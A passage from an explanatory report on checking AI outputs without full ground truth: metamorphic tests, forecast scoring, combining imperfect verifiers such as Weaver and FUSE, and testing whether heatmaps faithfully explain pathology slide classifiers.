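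Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell how many wrong proofs the company discarded before the release, or how it recognised that they were wrong.

A Lean proof saves experts a lot of work because they can read the statement and definitions instead of the whole argument. But when Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, he found only seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae.

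The written paper can also differ from the formal proof. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The solution took 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Even so, the Lean proof doesn't verify the argument in the paper.

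A correct answer may also not be what its publisher claims. Proof checkers, for example, don't test whether a result is new. According to SiliconANGLE, an OpenAI executive announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing solutions in the literature.

### Metamorphic relations

Most outputs of a slide classifier or a text classifier have no exact checker. The auditor may still know how the correct answer should behave when the input changes. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. The simplest kind requires that a change $T$ leave the output alone:

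$$f(T(x)) = f(x)$$

Mirroring an image of a microscope slide doesn't change whether the tissue is cancerous, so the diagnosis should stay the same. If a two-class network labels the original image healthy and the mirrored one cancerous, exactly one of the two outputs is wrong, and an auditor can tell this without asking a pathologist.

Flips of this kind also give a minimum error rate. Suppose mirroring changes the diagnosis for 60 of 1,000 slides. One output in each of those 60 pairs must be wrong, so at least 60 of the network's 2,000 outputs are wrong, an error rate of at least 3% over originals and mirror images. The test can't give a maximum error rate, because a network that labels every slide healthy never flips, and neither does one that gets every diagnosis backwards.

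Another relation requires the output to change. If the auditor adds patches that an expert has confirmed as tumour to a slide that the network called healthy, the new output must be "cancer". This test catches a network that calls every slide healthy. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the original slide was healthy, because the slide with the added patches contains cancer either way. She does need a few confirmed patches, but she can reuse them on thousands of slides.

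Varying the number of added patches provides more information, because a small tumour may contribute too little to affect the result when a network averages tens of thousands of patches. If adding 500 patches changes the diagnosis but adding 5 does not, the network will probably miss small tumours of that type.

The network can still pass this test for the wrong reason. Laboratories stain tissue in slightly different colours, so the network may be responding to the colour of patches added from another hospital rather than to the cancer in them. The auditor can check this by adding healthy patches from that other hospital. If those also change the diagnosis to cancer, the earlier pass doesn't show that the network recognises cancer.

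Some relations hold automatically. A network that takes a weighted average of its patches, with weights that don't depend on position, gives the same result for any patch order, so shuffling the patches doesn't test what it has learned. Other relations are false for the task. Mirroring a chest X-ray moves the heart to the other side of the chest, which is a real but rare abnormality, so a change in the model's output might be correct.

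Failing one of these tests proves that there is an error somewhere, but passing any number of them doesn't prove that the diagnosis is correct. A network could give a stable output on a slide it classifies as healthy, and detect the tumour patches that the auditor added, but still miss a different type of tumour that it never learned to detect.

### Later outcomes and independent measurements

Some outputs are forecasts, which can be checked once the outcome is known. The auditor should record all forecasts before then, so that nobody can revise them or drop the wrong ones afterwards.

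A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability forecast was accurate. If a network gives a patient a 70% chance of surviving five years and she dies, the forecast may still have been exactly right. To check it, the auditor has to examine the outcomes of many patients with similar forecasts. Among 100 patients with a 70% forecast, about 70 should survive if the forecasts are accurate, though chance could move that number by 9 in either direction.

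The Brier score measures forecasts of this kind. It is the squared difference between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $y$, where $y$ is 1 if the patient survives and 0 if she doesn't. If her true chance of survival is $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

A lower score is better, and the best forecast $p$ equals the true chance $q$. If the true chance of survival is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 90% scores 0.25. But if this patient survives, the 90% forecast scores 0.01 and the 70% forecast scores 0.09, so it takes many patients to tell which forecast is better.

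Missing outcomes add uncertainty. If, after five years, 60 of the 100 patients are alive, 25 have died, and the hospital has lost touch with 15, the survival rate is between 60% and 75%. Leaving out the missing patients gives 71%, which is right only if they fared like the others.

People also act on forecasts, which can change the outcome. A doctor who sees a poor forecast may choose a stronger treatment, and if the patient then survives, the forecast looks wrong even if it was right for the original treatment. Similarly, if the property company's technician repairs every flagged boiler, no accident follows, whether or not the boiler was dangerous. The boiler's condition when he arrives is much better evidence than the absence of an accident.

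His visit is an independent measurement, one that uses neither the model's output nor the source of its training labels. Such a measurement can settle a case without waiting for an outcome. When a network predicts from a slide that a tumour carries a TP53 mutation, a laboratory can sequence the tumour's DNA to check, although a sample from one part of the tumour might miss a mutation in another. For a chest X-ray network trained on labels from radiologists' reports, a CT scan would be independent, but another reading of the same report would not.

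### When several imperfect verifiers agree

Often the auditor has no exact checker and can't wait for an outcome. She can compare the output with those of other models, but how much their agreement should reassure her depends on whether the models' errors are related.

Suppose the property company asks a language model to name the cause of faults that its technicians couldn't explain, and 30% of the answers are correct. Three other models act as verifiers. Each accepts 80% of the correct answers and rejects 80% of the wrong ones. If their errors are independent, all three accept a correct answer with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$ and a wrong one with probability $0.2^3 = 0.008$. An answer that all three accept is therefore correct with probability

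$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.512}{0.3 \times 0.512 + 0.7 \times 0.008} = 0.96$$

If the verifiers always err together, two of them add nothing, and the probability is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = 0.63$$

Real verifiers fall somewhere between these two extremes. The middle rows of this table show the case where all three verifiers give the same verdict on a random fraction of the answers and judge the rest independently.

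| Answers with a shared verdict | Answers that all three accept | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 96% |
| 10% | 18% | 89% |
| 50% | 27% | 73% |
| All | 38% | 63% |

When the verifiers share a verdict on only a tenth of the answers, the error rate among accepted answers rises from under 4% to more than 10%. Adding more verifiers of the same kind would not help much, because they would share the same verdicts on those answers.

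The result also depends on how often the answers are right. If only 5% were correct, an answer that all three verifiers accepted would have a 77% chance of being right if their errors were independent, and 17% if their errors were fully shared. An auditor who knew the starting rate and the verifiers' accuracy could work out which row of the table applied by counting how often all three accept, but she would usually need expert labels to know either.

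### Weaver

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to choose among many answers to one question. When the language model Llama 3.3 70B answered each question once, it was right 68.4% of the time on average over four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. When it answered each question 100 times, at least one answer was right for 91.9% of the questions, and a perfect verifier would pick a right answer for all of those.

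The Weaver method combines 33 imperfect verifiers. Some are reward models, which give an answer a numerical score, and others are language models that reply yes or no. The best and worst differed by as much as 37.5 points in how often they picked a correct answer, which is a good reason not to weight them equally.

Weaver first rescales every verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1 and uses a threshold to turn them into "accept" or "reject". It then drops verifiers that accept or reject nearly everything. For instance, if between 20% and 80% of the answers are correct, it keeps only verifiers whose acceptance rate is in the same range. In one comparison, dropping both extremes raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%.

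The next step is a label model like those that rate labelling rules. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that are correct, and let verifier $i$ accept a share $s_i$ of the correct answers and a share $\alpha_i$ of the wrong ones. If the verifiers' errors are independent given the truth, then

$$P(i \text{ accepts}) = \pi s_i + (1-\pi)\alpha_i$$

$$P(i \text{ and } j \text{ both accept}) = \pi s_i s_j + (1-\pi)\alpha_i\alpha_j$$

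The left-hand sides come from counting verdicts. Weaver takes $\pi$ from a small labelled set and searches for the values of $s_i$ and $\alpha_i$ that best fit all the equations. It then calculates each answer's probability of being correct, as in the example with three verifiers, and returns the answer with the highest probability.

The labelled set covers about 1% of the questions, often only five to ten of them. In a test that varied the size of this set, average accuracy was 84.5% with 1% of the questions labelled and 87.5% with 5%, and labelling more than 5% brought no further gain. Labelling takes little work because each question has one short correct answer. Once an expert supplies that answer, a program can label all 100 attempts at the question by comparing them with it. If the company's model explained the cause of a fault in free text, somebody would have to read each explanation.

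Weaver doesn't test whether the errors are independent. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that thresholding and dropping verifiers weakened the dependence between them, and that the average correlation between two verifiers' scores was about 0.03. But strong positive and negative correlations can average out to near zero. Lee and colleagues found large correlations of both signs between reward models in the same data, even after separating correct answers from wrong ones.

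Wrongly assuming that verifiers are independent does less harm when choosing among answers than when judging a single one. In the table of three verifiers, an answer that all three accept is the best choice in every row, so a method that makes this assumption will still pick it. But the method will also report a 96% chance that the answer is right when the true figure may be 63%. High selection accuracy is therefore not evidence that Weaver's probability for a particular answer is reliable.

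Running 33 verifiers takes a lot of computation, but a small network can be trained to reproduce Weaver's combined probabilities. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, this network kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance and cut the total computation for generating and checking answers by about 97%. Its training labels are Weaver's probabilities, so it is also weakly supervised and needs its own audit.

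### FUSE

FUSE, a method from Lee and colleagues, does the same job without any of the correct answers that Weaver uses to estimate $\pi$. It can do so because it measures how verdicts vary together among groups of three verifiers as well as pairs.

Write "accept" as $+1$ and "reject" as $-1$. Let $b$ be the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, and let $d_i = s_i - \alpha_i$ measure how well verifier $i$ tells them apart. If the errors in each group of three verifiers are independent given the truth, the covariances of two and three verifiers are

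$$\Sigma_{ij} = (1-b^2)\,d_i d_j, \qquad T_{ijk} = -2b(1-b^2)\,d_i d_j d_k$$

Dividing the second by the first leaves $-2b\,d_k$, which doesn't depend on $i$ or $j$. That is why unequal ratios reveal dependence.

In the example with 30% correct answers and independent verifiers, an auditor who saw only the verdicts would find $\Sigma = 0.302$ and $T = 0.145$, a ratio of 0.48. Since the verifiers are equally good, squaring the ratio and dividing by $\Sigma$ removes $d$:

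$$\frac{0.48^2}{0.302} = \frac{4b^2}{1-b^2}$$

This gives $b = -0.4$ and $d = 0.6$. The value of $b$ means that 30% of the answers are correct. Combined with the verifiers' acceptance rate of 38%, these results give the right values for $s$ (80%) and $\alpha$ (20%). The sign of $b$ comes from assuming that most verifiers do better than chance.

The calculation gives the wrong result when the verifiers always err together. Then $\Sigma = 0.942$ and $T = 0.452$, and the ratio is again 0.48. The same steps now imply that 38% of the answers are correct and that the verifiers never make a mistake. The check for dependence does not detect the shared errors, because every ratio is the same.

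FUSE reduces dependence among the verifiers where it can. It chooses a threshold for each verifier that makes the ratios as equal as possible, then estimates $b$, $s_i$ and $\alpha_i$ from the resulting verdicts. For every group of three verifiers, it calculates the probability that an answer is correct, then averages over all the groups. Working in groups of three avoids the stronger assumption that all the verifiers are independent at once. FUSE then fits a weighted combination of the original scores to the averaged probabilities and returns the answer with the highest combined score.

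FUSE can do all this separately for each question, so a verifier that is good at algebra and poor at chemistry gets a different weight on each. However, the assumption that most verifiers beat chance must then also hold for each question. On a question with a tempting wrong answer, most verifiers may accept it, and FUSE would treat the few that reject it as unreliable.

### How well the combinations choose

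Lee and colleagues ran both methods on the answers and verdicts the Weaver team had published, giving Weaver labels for 5% of the questions. They also ran two harder tests. For the first, Gemini 3 Pro Preview generated 50 answers to each of 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and seven verifiers checked them. For the second, a smaller Qwen model generated 50 answers to each of 123 modified problems from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and nine verifiers checked them. The Llama columns in this table average the results on four benchmarks: GPQA, MATH500, MMLU and MMLU Pro.

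| How the answer is chosen | Llama 70B | Llama 8B | Humanity's Last Exam | IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no choice | 68.4% | 47.2% | 52.1% | 53.3% |
| Most common answer | 72.1% | 57.3% | – | 57.7% |
| Plain average of verifiers | 83.0% | 65.5% | 51.4% | 63.8% |
| Logistic regression on 5% labels | 87.6% | 67.4% | 53.4% | 60.2% |
| Weaver | 86.2% | 68.7% | 51.2% | 62.1% |
| FUSE | 86.3% | 69.8% | 54.3% | 63.8% |
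| Perfect choice | 91.9% | 97.4% | – | – |

Weaver's paper gives its Llama 70B average as 87.7%, slightly above the 86.7% of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. That lead depends on Weaver's GPQA score, which the paper lists as 72.1% on GPQA Diamond. But the other figures in that column match Lee and colleagues' figures for the larger GPQA set. When Lee and colleagues ran Weaver's published code, it scored 66.4% on the larger set and 64.1% on Diamond. With 66.4%, Weaver's average falls just below o3-mini's.

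The Weaver paper compares its method with a plain average of ten highly ranked reward models, which reached 69.1%. A plain average of all the verifiers, which also needs no labels, is a stronger baseline and reached 83.0% on the same answers. Most of Weaver's gain over a single answer therefore comes from having many varied verifiers, and estimating their accuracy adds about three points.

Weaver and FUSE each won five of the ten comparisons on the Llama data, which included GPQA Diamond. With the 8B model, FUSE was well ahead on mathematics (83.9% against 74.8%) and well behind on GPQA (40.5% against 47.1%). That seems a good result for FUSE, which uses no labels. But logistic regression, trained on the same 5% of labelled questions, did better than both on the 70B answers, so expert labels are still worth having where an auditor can get them.

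Labels from the wrong task can hurt performance. On a mix of questions from five benchmarks, FUSE beat Weaver by 4.3 points on the 8B answers when Weaver's labels came from all five, and by 6.8 points when they came only from GPQA. A company that labelled only boiler faults and then used Weaver on lift faults could expect a similar effect.

The gains nearly disappeared on the hardest questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, FUSE beat choosing an answer at random by 2.2 points, or about 14 of 649 questions, while Weaver and the plain average did slightly worse than random. Lee and colleagues kept only questions that the generator answered correctly at least once, so every question had a correct answer to find. The four strongest verifiers also tended to agree with each other even after allowing for whether the answer was correct. On the IMO problems, where the verifiers had similar accuracies and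 their errors were close to independent, the plain average did as well as FUSE.

These tests measure whether a method picks a correct answer from a set of candidates. The property company's question about one boiler is harder, because the right response may be to reject every candidate. On 19% of the GPQA questions, all 100 of Llama 70B's answers were wrong, so a method that always returns its highest-scoring answer returned a wrong one.

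## Finding which part of the input drove the output

A network can correctly diagnose cancer by relying on a pen mark beside the tumour, but it may then misdiagnose a slide that has a pen mark and no tumour. Comparing the diagnosis with the slide's single label doesn't show which of the slide's thousands of patches the network used.

Many slide classifiers come with a heatmap that colours each patch by its importance. A heatmap is faithful if it marks the patches that the output depends on, whether or not a pathologist finds them plausible. Heatmap methods measure importance in very different ways, so an auditor has to know which measure a heatmap shows.

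### Why an attention weight is not a contribution

The most common heatmap shows attention weights. Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, give the standard formula. A pretrained network turns patch $i$ into a list of numbers $h_i$, and a small attention network gives the patch a score $u_i$. The slide's summary $H$ is then a weighted average:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(u_i)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j)}, \qquad H = \sum_i a_i h_i$$

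The attention weights $a_i$ are positive and add up to 1. If the final layer is linear with coefficients $w$, and we leave out its constant, the cancer score is

$$z = w \cdot H = \sum_i a_i s_i, \qquad s_i = w \cdot h_i$$

Patch $i$ therefore contributes $a_i s_i$, its attention weight times its class score. A patch with a weight of 0.6 and a class score of 0.1 adds 0.06, while a patch with a weight of 0.1 and a class score of 5 adds 0.5. The heatmap makes the first patch six times as bright, although the second contributes about eight times as much. A class score can also be negative, so a bright patch may be evidence against cancer.

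A patch's contribution also differs from the effect of removing it. Suppose the rest of this slide has a total weight of 0.3 and a class score of 0, so that $z = 0.56$. When the auditor deletes a patch, the other weights grow until they add up to 1 again, and the cancer score changes by

$$\frac{a_i\,(z - s_i)}{1 - a_i}$$

Deleting the second patch lowers the score from 0.56 to 0.07. Deleting the first patch raises it to 1.25, even though that patch's contribution was positive, because the second patch then gets a larger share of the weight. An auditor can therefore correctly find both that a patch added to the score and that the score would have been higher without it.

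Real networks are often more complicated than this example. If the layers after the average are non-linear, the output no longer splits into one term per patch. Some designs, such as TransMIL, also mix information between patches before averaging, so the numbers for one patch may partly reflect other patches.

### Gradients and relevance

A gradient map shows how much the output would change if someone altered each part of the input very slightly. For the attention network above, the gradient for patch $i$ is

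$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial h_i} = a_i\,\bigl[\,w + (s_i - z)\,\nabla u_i\,\bigr]$$

where $\nabla u_i$ is the gradient of the patch's attention score. The attention weight multiplies everything else, so a patch with almost no attention usually gets almost no gradient. A gradient map can therefore inherit much of the attention map's ranking.

Gradients can also vanish where the evidence is strongest. For example, a network might detect tumour in two places, with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and output $1-(1-x_1)(1-x_2)$. If both strengths are 1, a slight change to either leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero. Integrated gradients, a variant of the method, averages the gradient along a path from a chosen starting point to the real input. Starting from $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, it gives each place a score of 0.5, which seems right. But the result depends on the starting point,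 and tissue has no obvious "empty" state to use as one.

Grad-CAM draws a coarser map for networks that process images through layers of filters. The last such layer produces several grids of numbers $A^k$, one for each filter. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score $y$ over each grid, uses that average as the grid's weight, and adds the weighted grids together:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{m}}, \qquad \text{map}_m = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_m\Bigr)$$

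Here $M$ is the number of cells in a grid. If a 512-pixel patch is reduced to a 16 by 16 grid, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is too coarse to pick out a single small nucleus. The maximum also removes every negative value, so the map can't show evidence against the diagnosis.

Innani, You and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that gradient maps are sensitive to differences between scanners, stains and hospitals, and they call the gradient signal correlational rather than causal. It might be more exact to say that a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the input, whereas a pathologist usually wants to know the effect of a large one, such as removing the tumour.

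Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) shares out the output itself. It works backwards through the network and gives each unit a part of the next layer's relevance in proportion to what the unit sent forward. If unit $j$ has value $x_j$ and sends $x_j w_{jk}$ to unit $k$, its relevance is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{x_j w_{jk}}{\epsilon_k + \sum_{j'} x_{j'} w_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

The small number $\epsilon_k$ keeps the denominator away from zero. Hense and colleagues adapted LRP to multiple instance learning in xMIL (2024). They add up the relevance of the numbers that represent a patch to give the patch one score, which can be positive or negative.

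Attention layers need a separate rule, and a common one treats the attention weights as fixed numbers. In the linear example, this gives the two patches scores of 0.06 and 0.5, which exactly match their contributions and clearly improve on the raw weights. But the rule ignores that including one patch reduces the weight on the other, so the first patch gets a positive score even though deleting it would raise the output.

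LRP has trouble when large terms cancel. If two units send 10 and −9.9, the total is 0.1, and without $\epsilon_k$ the formula multiplies the incoming relevance by 100 for the first unit and by −99 for the second. A larger $\epsilon_k$ shrinks these factors but also loses some of the relevance. Different choices of $\epsilon_k$ give different maps for the same network, so the auditor has to test the map.

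### Networks that compute their own map

Engineers can also build the network so that its output comes from the map. An additive model, such as the one that Afonso and colleagues used, scores each patch and then adds up the scores:

$$z = \sum_i g(a_i h_i)$$

Here $g$ is a small network, and the scores sum exactly to the output. The loss in accuracy can be small. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) compared an additive model with standard attention at telling two types of lung cancer apart. The additive model had an AUC of 0.946, and standard attention had 0.976. On the paper's three other tasks scored by AUC, the gap was under 0.02.

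Patch scores that sum exactly to the model's output are still a limited explanation of it. The attention weights depend on the whole slide, so removing one patch changes the scores of all the others. The model also performs poorly when the meaning of a patch depends on which other patches are present. If two tissue types indicate disease only when they occur together, an additive model has no term for the combination and has to split its effect between their separate scores.

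Another design outputs a segmentation, a map that marks each location as diseased or healthy, although its training images have only one label each. The network gives every location $j$ a disease probability $p_j$, a pooling step turns these into one probability for the image, and training compares that with the image's label. The choice of pooling shapes the map. If the image's probability is the highest $p_j$, one bright location satisfies a positive label, and the network may mark only a small part of the tumour. If it is the average, a tumour that fills 5% of the image can raise it to only 0.05, so training pushes the network to mark healthy tissue too. A compromise is

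$$P = \frac{1}{r}\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,r p_j}\Bigr)$$

which behaves like the maximum when $r$ is large and like the average when $r$ is small.

The pooling step computes the image-level output from this map alone. But the network computes each $p_j$ from a window of surrounding pixels, so a bright location may reflect something elsewhere in the window. The network also can't learn from the labels where the disease is if something else always appears with it. For example, if every cancer slide has a pen mark and no healthy slide does, a map of pen marks predicts every label correctly.

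Researchers can check how closely a map follows the disease by comparing it with outlines drawn by experts. Li and Su did this with attention maps on CAMELYON16, a set of lymph-node slides with expert tumour outlines. They used the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the map and the outline, divided by the sum of their areas. Standard attention scored 0.42, and the best result was 0.60. A low score can mean that the map is a poor explanation or that the network needs only part of a tumour to recognise it.

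### Keeping and removing the highlighted patches

The most direct test of a heatmap is to change the input and run the network again. Let $X$ be all the patches on a slide, $S$ the highlighted ones and $f$ the network's output. Li and Su call $S$ sufficient if keeping it alone barely changes the output, and necessary if removing it changes the output substantially:

$$|f(S) - f(X)| \le \delta_s, \qquad |f(X \setminus S) - f(X)| \ge \delta_n$$

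A tester has to paint over part of an ordinary photo to remove it, and Innani and colleagues caution that blank squares in a tissue image are artefacts that distort the result. Slides mostly avoid this problem because a MIL network accepts any number of patches, so the tester can leave some out.

Li and Su ran both tests with nine network designs on nine datasets, highlighting about 5% of the patches on each slide. The average score with all patches was 0.718.

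| How the patches were chosen | Change when kept alone | Change when removed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.180 | +0.001 |
| Attention | −0.078 | −0.033 |
| Gradient | −0.063 | −0.042 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.056 | −0.048 |
| Occlusion | −0.050 | −0.052 |
| GCE-MIL | +0.004 | −0.176 |

Attention clearly beat random choice, so the weights contain information. But the most attended patches alone were not enough to preserve performance, and the networks did nearly as well without them. Occlusion, which ranks parts of the input by how much removing them changes the output, did somewhat better but took 8.7 times as long as attention.

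The small loss after removal doesn't prove that the networks didn't use those patches. On BRACS, a set of breast-tissue slides with seven diagnostic categories, Li and Su searched for separate groups of patches that were each sufficient, meaning that the group preserved the predicted category and lowered its probability by no more than 0.05. With groups of eight patches, 73% of slides had at least two sufficient groups and 50% had at least three. Random groups of eight were almost never sufficient. However, the figure fell to 29% with groups of 32.

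If two groups are each enough for the diagnosis, removing only one hardly changes the output, because the other remains. A small change therefore doesn't show that the removed group was irrelevant. The auditor can look for further groups and remove them together. A heatmap with a single ranking can't show that the groups are alternatives.

Li and Su have an interest in these results, because GCE-MIL is their own rival to attention. It compares each patch with eight written descriptions of tissue, such as "gland formation" or "necrosis", and learns a gate $\pi_i$ between 0 and 1 that decides how much of the patch to use. If $r_{im}$ is how well patch $i$ matches description $m$, the selected patches cover that description to the extent

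$$v_m = 1 - \prod_i (1 - \pi_i r_{im})$$

Two fully selected patches, each with a match of 0.8, give a coverage of 0.96, so a third similar patch adds little. Training penalises the network if the average gate rises above 5%. After training, the method keeps patches with a gate above 0.5 and adds others until every description reaches a coverage of 0.95.

GCE-MIL trains the classifier together with the gates, so the last row of the table describes different networks from the other rows. Its good results suggest that engineers can train a classifier to rely on a compact set of patches, but they don't show that the method would explain a classifier that a hospital already uses.

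Li and Su describe the score as F1, but five of the nine datasets concern survival and use the C-index, the share of patient pairs that a model puts in the right order of risk. Their comparison of explanation methods also includes two columns that, by the definitions in the paper, should match the results of keeping and removing patches, but don't. For attention, the loss after removal is 0.033 in one column and 0.107 in the other. The methods rank in the same order in both, so the ranking seems more reliable than the exact losses.

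A keep-only test also needs a fixed baseline, because some methods first narrow a slide to a pool of candidate patches and then choose the final patches from that pool. Suppose the network gives cancer a probability of 0.9 on the full slide, 0.6 on the pool and 0.6 on the final patches. The result on the final patches matches the pool's exactly but is 0.3 lower than the full slide's.

*CHARTER* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters whether selected patches are compared with the full slide or with the pool they came from. It tested two ways of building a pool of 1,024 patches, drew 32 patches at random from each pool, and checked how often those 32 preserved the network's prediction. In 4 of 15 comparisons, the better way of building the pool depended on whether the 32 patches were compared with the full slide or with the pool. The effect was strongest for TP53 mutations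 in lung cancer, where one kind of pool shifted the network's probabilities by 0.16 to 0.23 on average. An auditor who wants to explain the hospital's diagnosis should use the full slide, because the diagnosis was based on it.

### Randomising weights and shuffling positions

Another test alters the network instead of the slide, replacing the learned weights with random numbers and drawing the heatmap again. If the map barely changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed this test and found that some popular methods produced similar maps before and after the weights were replaced. Such methods may be tracing edges in the image, which can look convincing because tumours and glands have edges.

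For slides, the tester has to choose which weights to randomise. The network that turns patches into numbers is usually pretrained and already separates tumour from fat. Random attention layers on top of it may therefore produce a map that shows the two tissues differently, and in some draws the tumour will be brighter. The tester should repeat the randomisation and check whether the real map differs clearly from the random ones. A map that changes completely meets only a minimum requirement, since it could depend on the learned weights and still mark the wrong patches.

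A similar experiment can show whether the network uses how the tissue is arranged. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (Li and Su, 2026) kept the numbers for each patch but shuffled the patches' positions. This destroys any pattern larger than a patch while leaving the mixture of tissue types unchanged. On a breast-cancer dataset, several networks had almost the same AUC after shuffling, including TransMIL, which has components meant to model context. Those networks seem to rely mainly on which kinds of patch are present.

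A bright band along the edge of a tumour in a heatmap may look as if the network had detected an invasive front, but a network whose AUC stays the same after shuffling is probably responding to what is inside the patches. However, AUC depends only on how the network ranks slides, so individual probabilities could change without affecting it. An auditor interested in one slide should shuffle that slide and compare the network's outputs before and after. Li and Su again propose their own method as the remedy.

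### Planting evidence at a known place

In an artificial dataset, the researcher decides in advance which parts of the input a perfect explanation would mark, whereas nobody knows this for certain on a real slide. Chraki and colleagues used bags of handwritten digits with known rules. In the Adjacent Pairs task, a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, such as a 2 and a 3. In Four Bags, the class depends on whether the bag contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. The rules also determine which digits support a class and which count against it.

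They tested their own method, CAR-MIL, which trains two attention branches on top of the same classifier. The first learns to predict the correct class. The second learns to change the prediction while keeping its attention scores close to those of the first. The training loss adds up these aims:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \alpha L_{\text{difference}} + \lambda L_{\text{distance}}$$

Items that the first branch favours should support the prediction, and items that the second favours should count against it.

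The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100 when an explanation ranks every relevant digit above all the others. "Both" is the average of the results for supporting and opposing digits.

| Explanation | Adjacent Pairs, supporting | Adjacent Pairs, both | Four Bags, supporting | Four Bags, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.2 | 54.2 | 30.6 | 31.2 |
| Standard attention | 76.9 | 61.5 | 86.8 | 53.1 |
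| Additive model's scores | 66.7 | 67.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Standard network run on one digit at a time | 78.5 | 78.5 | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| CAR-MIL | 85.7 | 84.6 | 86.8 | 89.7 |

Standard attention finds supporting digits fairly well but opposing ones poorly. That was almost inevitable, because Chraki and colleagues treated low attention as evidence against the class, and a network also gives low attention to digits that don't matter. The method in the fourth row, running the existing network on one digit at a time, may be the most useful for an auditor. It requires no retraining, came close to CAR-MIL on Four Bags and slightly beat it on supporting digits, although Chraki and colleagues describe their method as the best on every measure. However, it can miss combinations of digits because it tests each digit alone.

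An explanation may score low in this kind of test because the network has not learned the rule. The test checks the explanation against what the rule uses, but the explanation is supposed to show what the network uses. On Adjacent Pairs, the standard network had an AUC of only 0.857, so it had not fully learned the rule, and a faithful explanation of its mistakes would lower the score. On Four Bags, its AUC was 0.991, so a low score is more likely to be due to the explanation.

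The same team also removed patches from breast-cancer slides in order of importance. CAR-MIL's confidence fell steadily, but the standard network's did not. This can happen because deleting a patch with a high attention weight and a low class score raises the output.

Adding confirmed tumour patches to a healthy slide can also test a heatmap on real slides. If the diagnosis changes to cancer, a faithful heatmap should mark the added patches. If the diagnosis doesn't change, a heatmap that still marks them is showing where the tumour is rather than what drove the output.

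Expert outlines provide a weaker version of this test because they show where the disease is but not whether the network used it. On CAMELYON16, Chraki and colleagues found that standard attention scored 93.2 at ranking tumour patches above healthy ones, while TransMIL scored 28.2 despite a slide-level AUC of 0.999. TransMIL probably did use the tumours to reach that accuracy, but its attention map probably fails to show how because the model mixes information from different patches before making the diagnosis.

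### Testing whether an attended patch is unusual

A bright patch may look no different from normal tissue. Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, developed a significance test for this. For each patch whose attention exceeds a threshold, they find the most similar patches in a collection of normal slides and choose the most central of these as a reference. They then measure the distance between the two lists of numbers, $x$ and $x_{\text{ref}}$:

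$$T = \frac{\lVert x - x_{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the random noise in normal patches. The null hypothesis is that the two patches differ only by this noise.

An ordinary test would be invalid because the data determined which patches to compare. Choosing patches for their high attention tends to pick unusual ones, which produces too many false alarms. Choosing a similar reference has the opposite effect. The corrected p-value asks how often noise alone would produce a distance at least as large *among cases that would have led to the same selection*:

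$$p = P(T \ge T_{\text{observed}} \mid \text{same patch attended, same reference chosen})$$

The full calculation also holds fixed every feature of the data except the distance. In simulations with a very strict attention threshold, the ordinary test gave far too many false alarms, while the corrected test kept the false alarm rate close to the intended 5%.

On CAMELYON16, the test found a significant difference for 57.0% of 1,962 attended patches from tumour slides and 3.7% of 297 from normal slides. It did not statistically distinguish the other 43.0% of attended patches on tumour slides from normal tissue. The evidence is limited because the 1,962 patches came from only nine slides, all from one hospital and all with large tumours. The test also assumes that the noise is Gaussian and equally large in every direction, which may not hold for real tissue.

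More importantly, the test doesn't use the network's output. A tissue fold or pen mark also differs from normal tissue and could easily be significant, while a patch that resembles normal tissue could still have influenced the diagnosis. The auditor can use the test to discard highlighted patches that show no visible sign of disease, but she has to remove a patch and rerun the network to learn whether it affected the output.

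### What a pathologist's review can show

Pathologists commonly look at a few heatmaps and judge whether they are reasonable. Innani and colleagues distinguish two properties that this practice tends to merge. An explanation has causal validity if changing the highlighted region changes the prediction, and causability if it helps an expert form a clinically meaningful understanding. It can have either property without the other.

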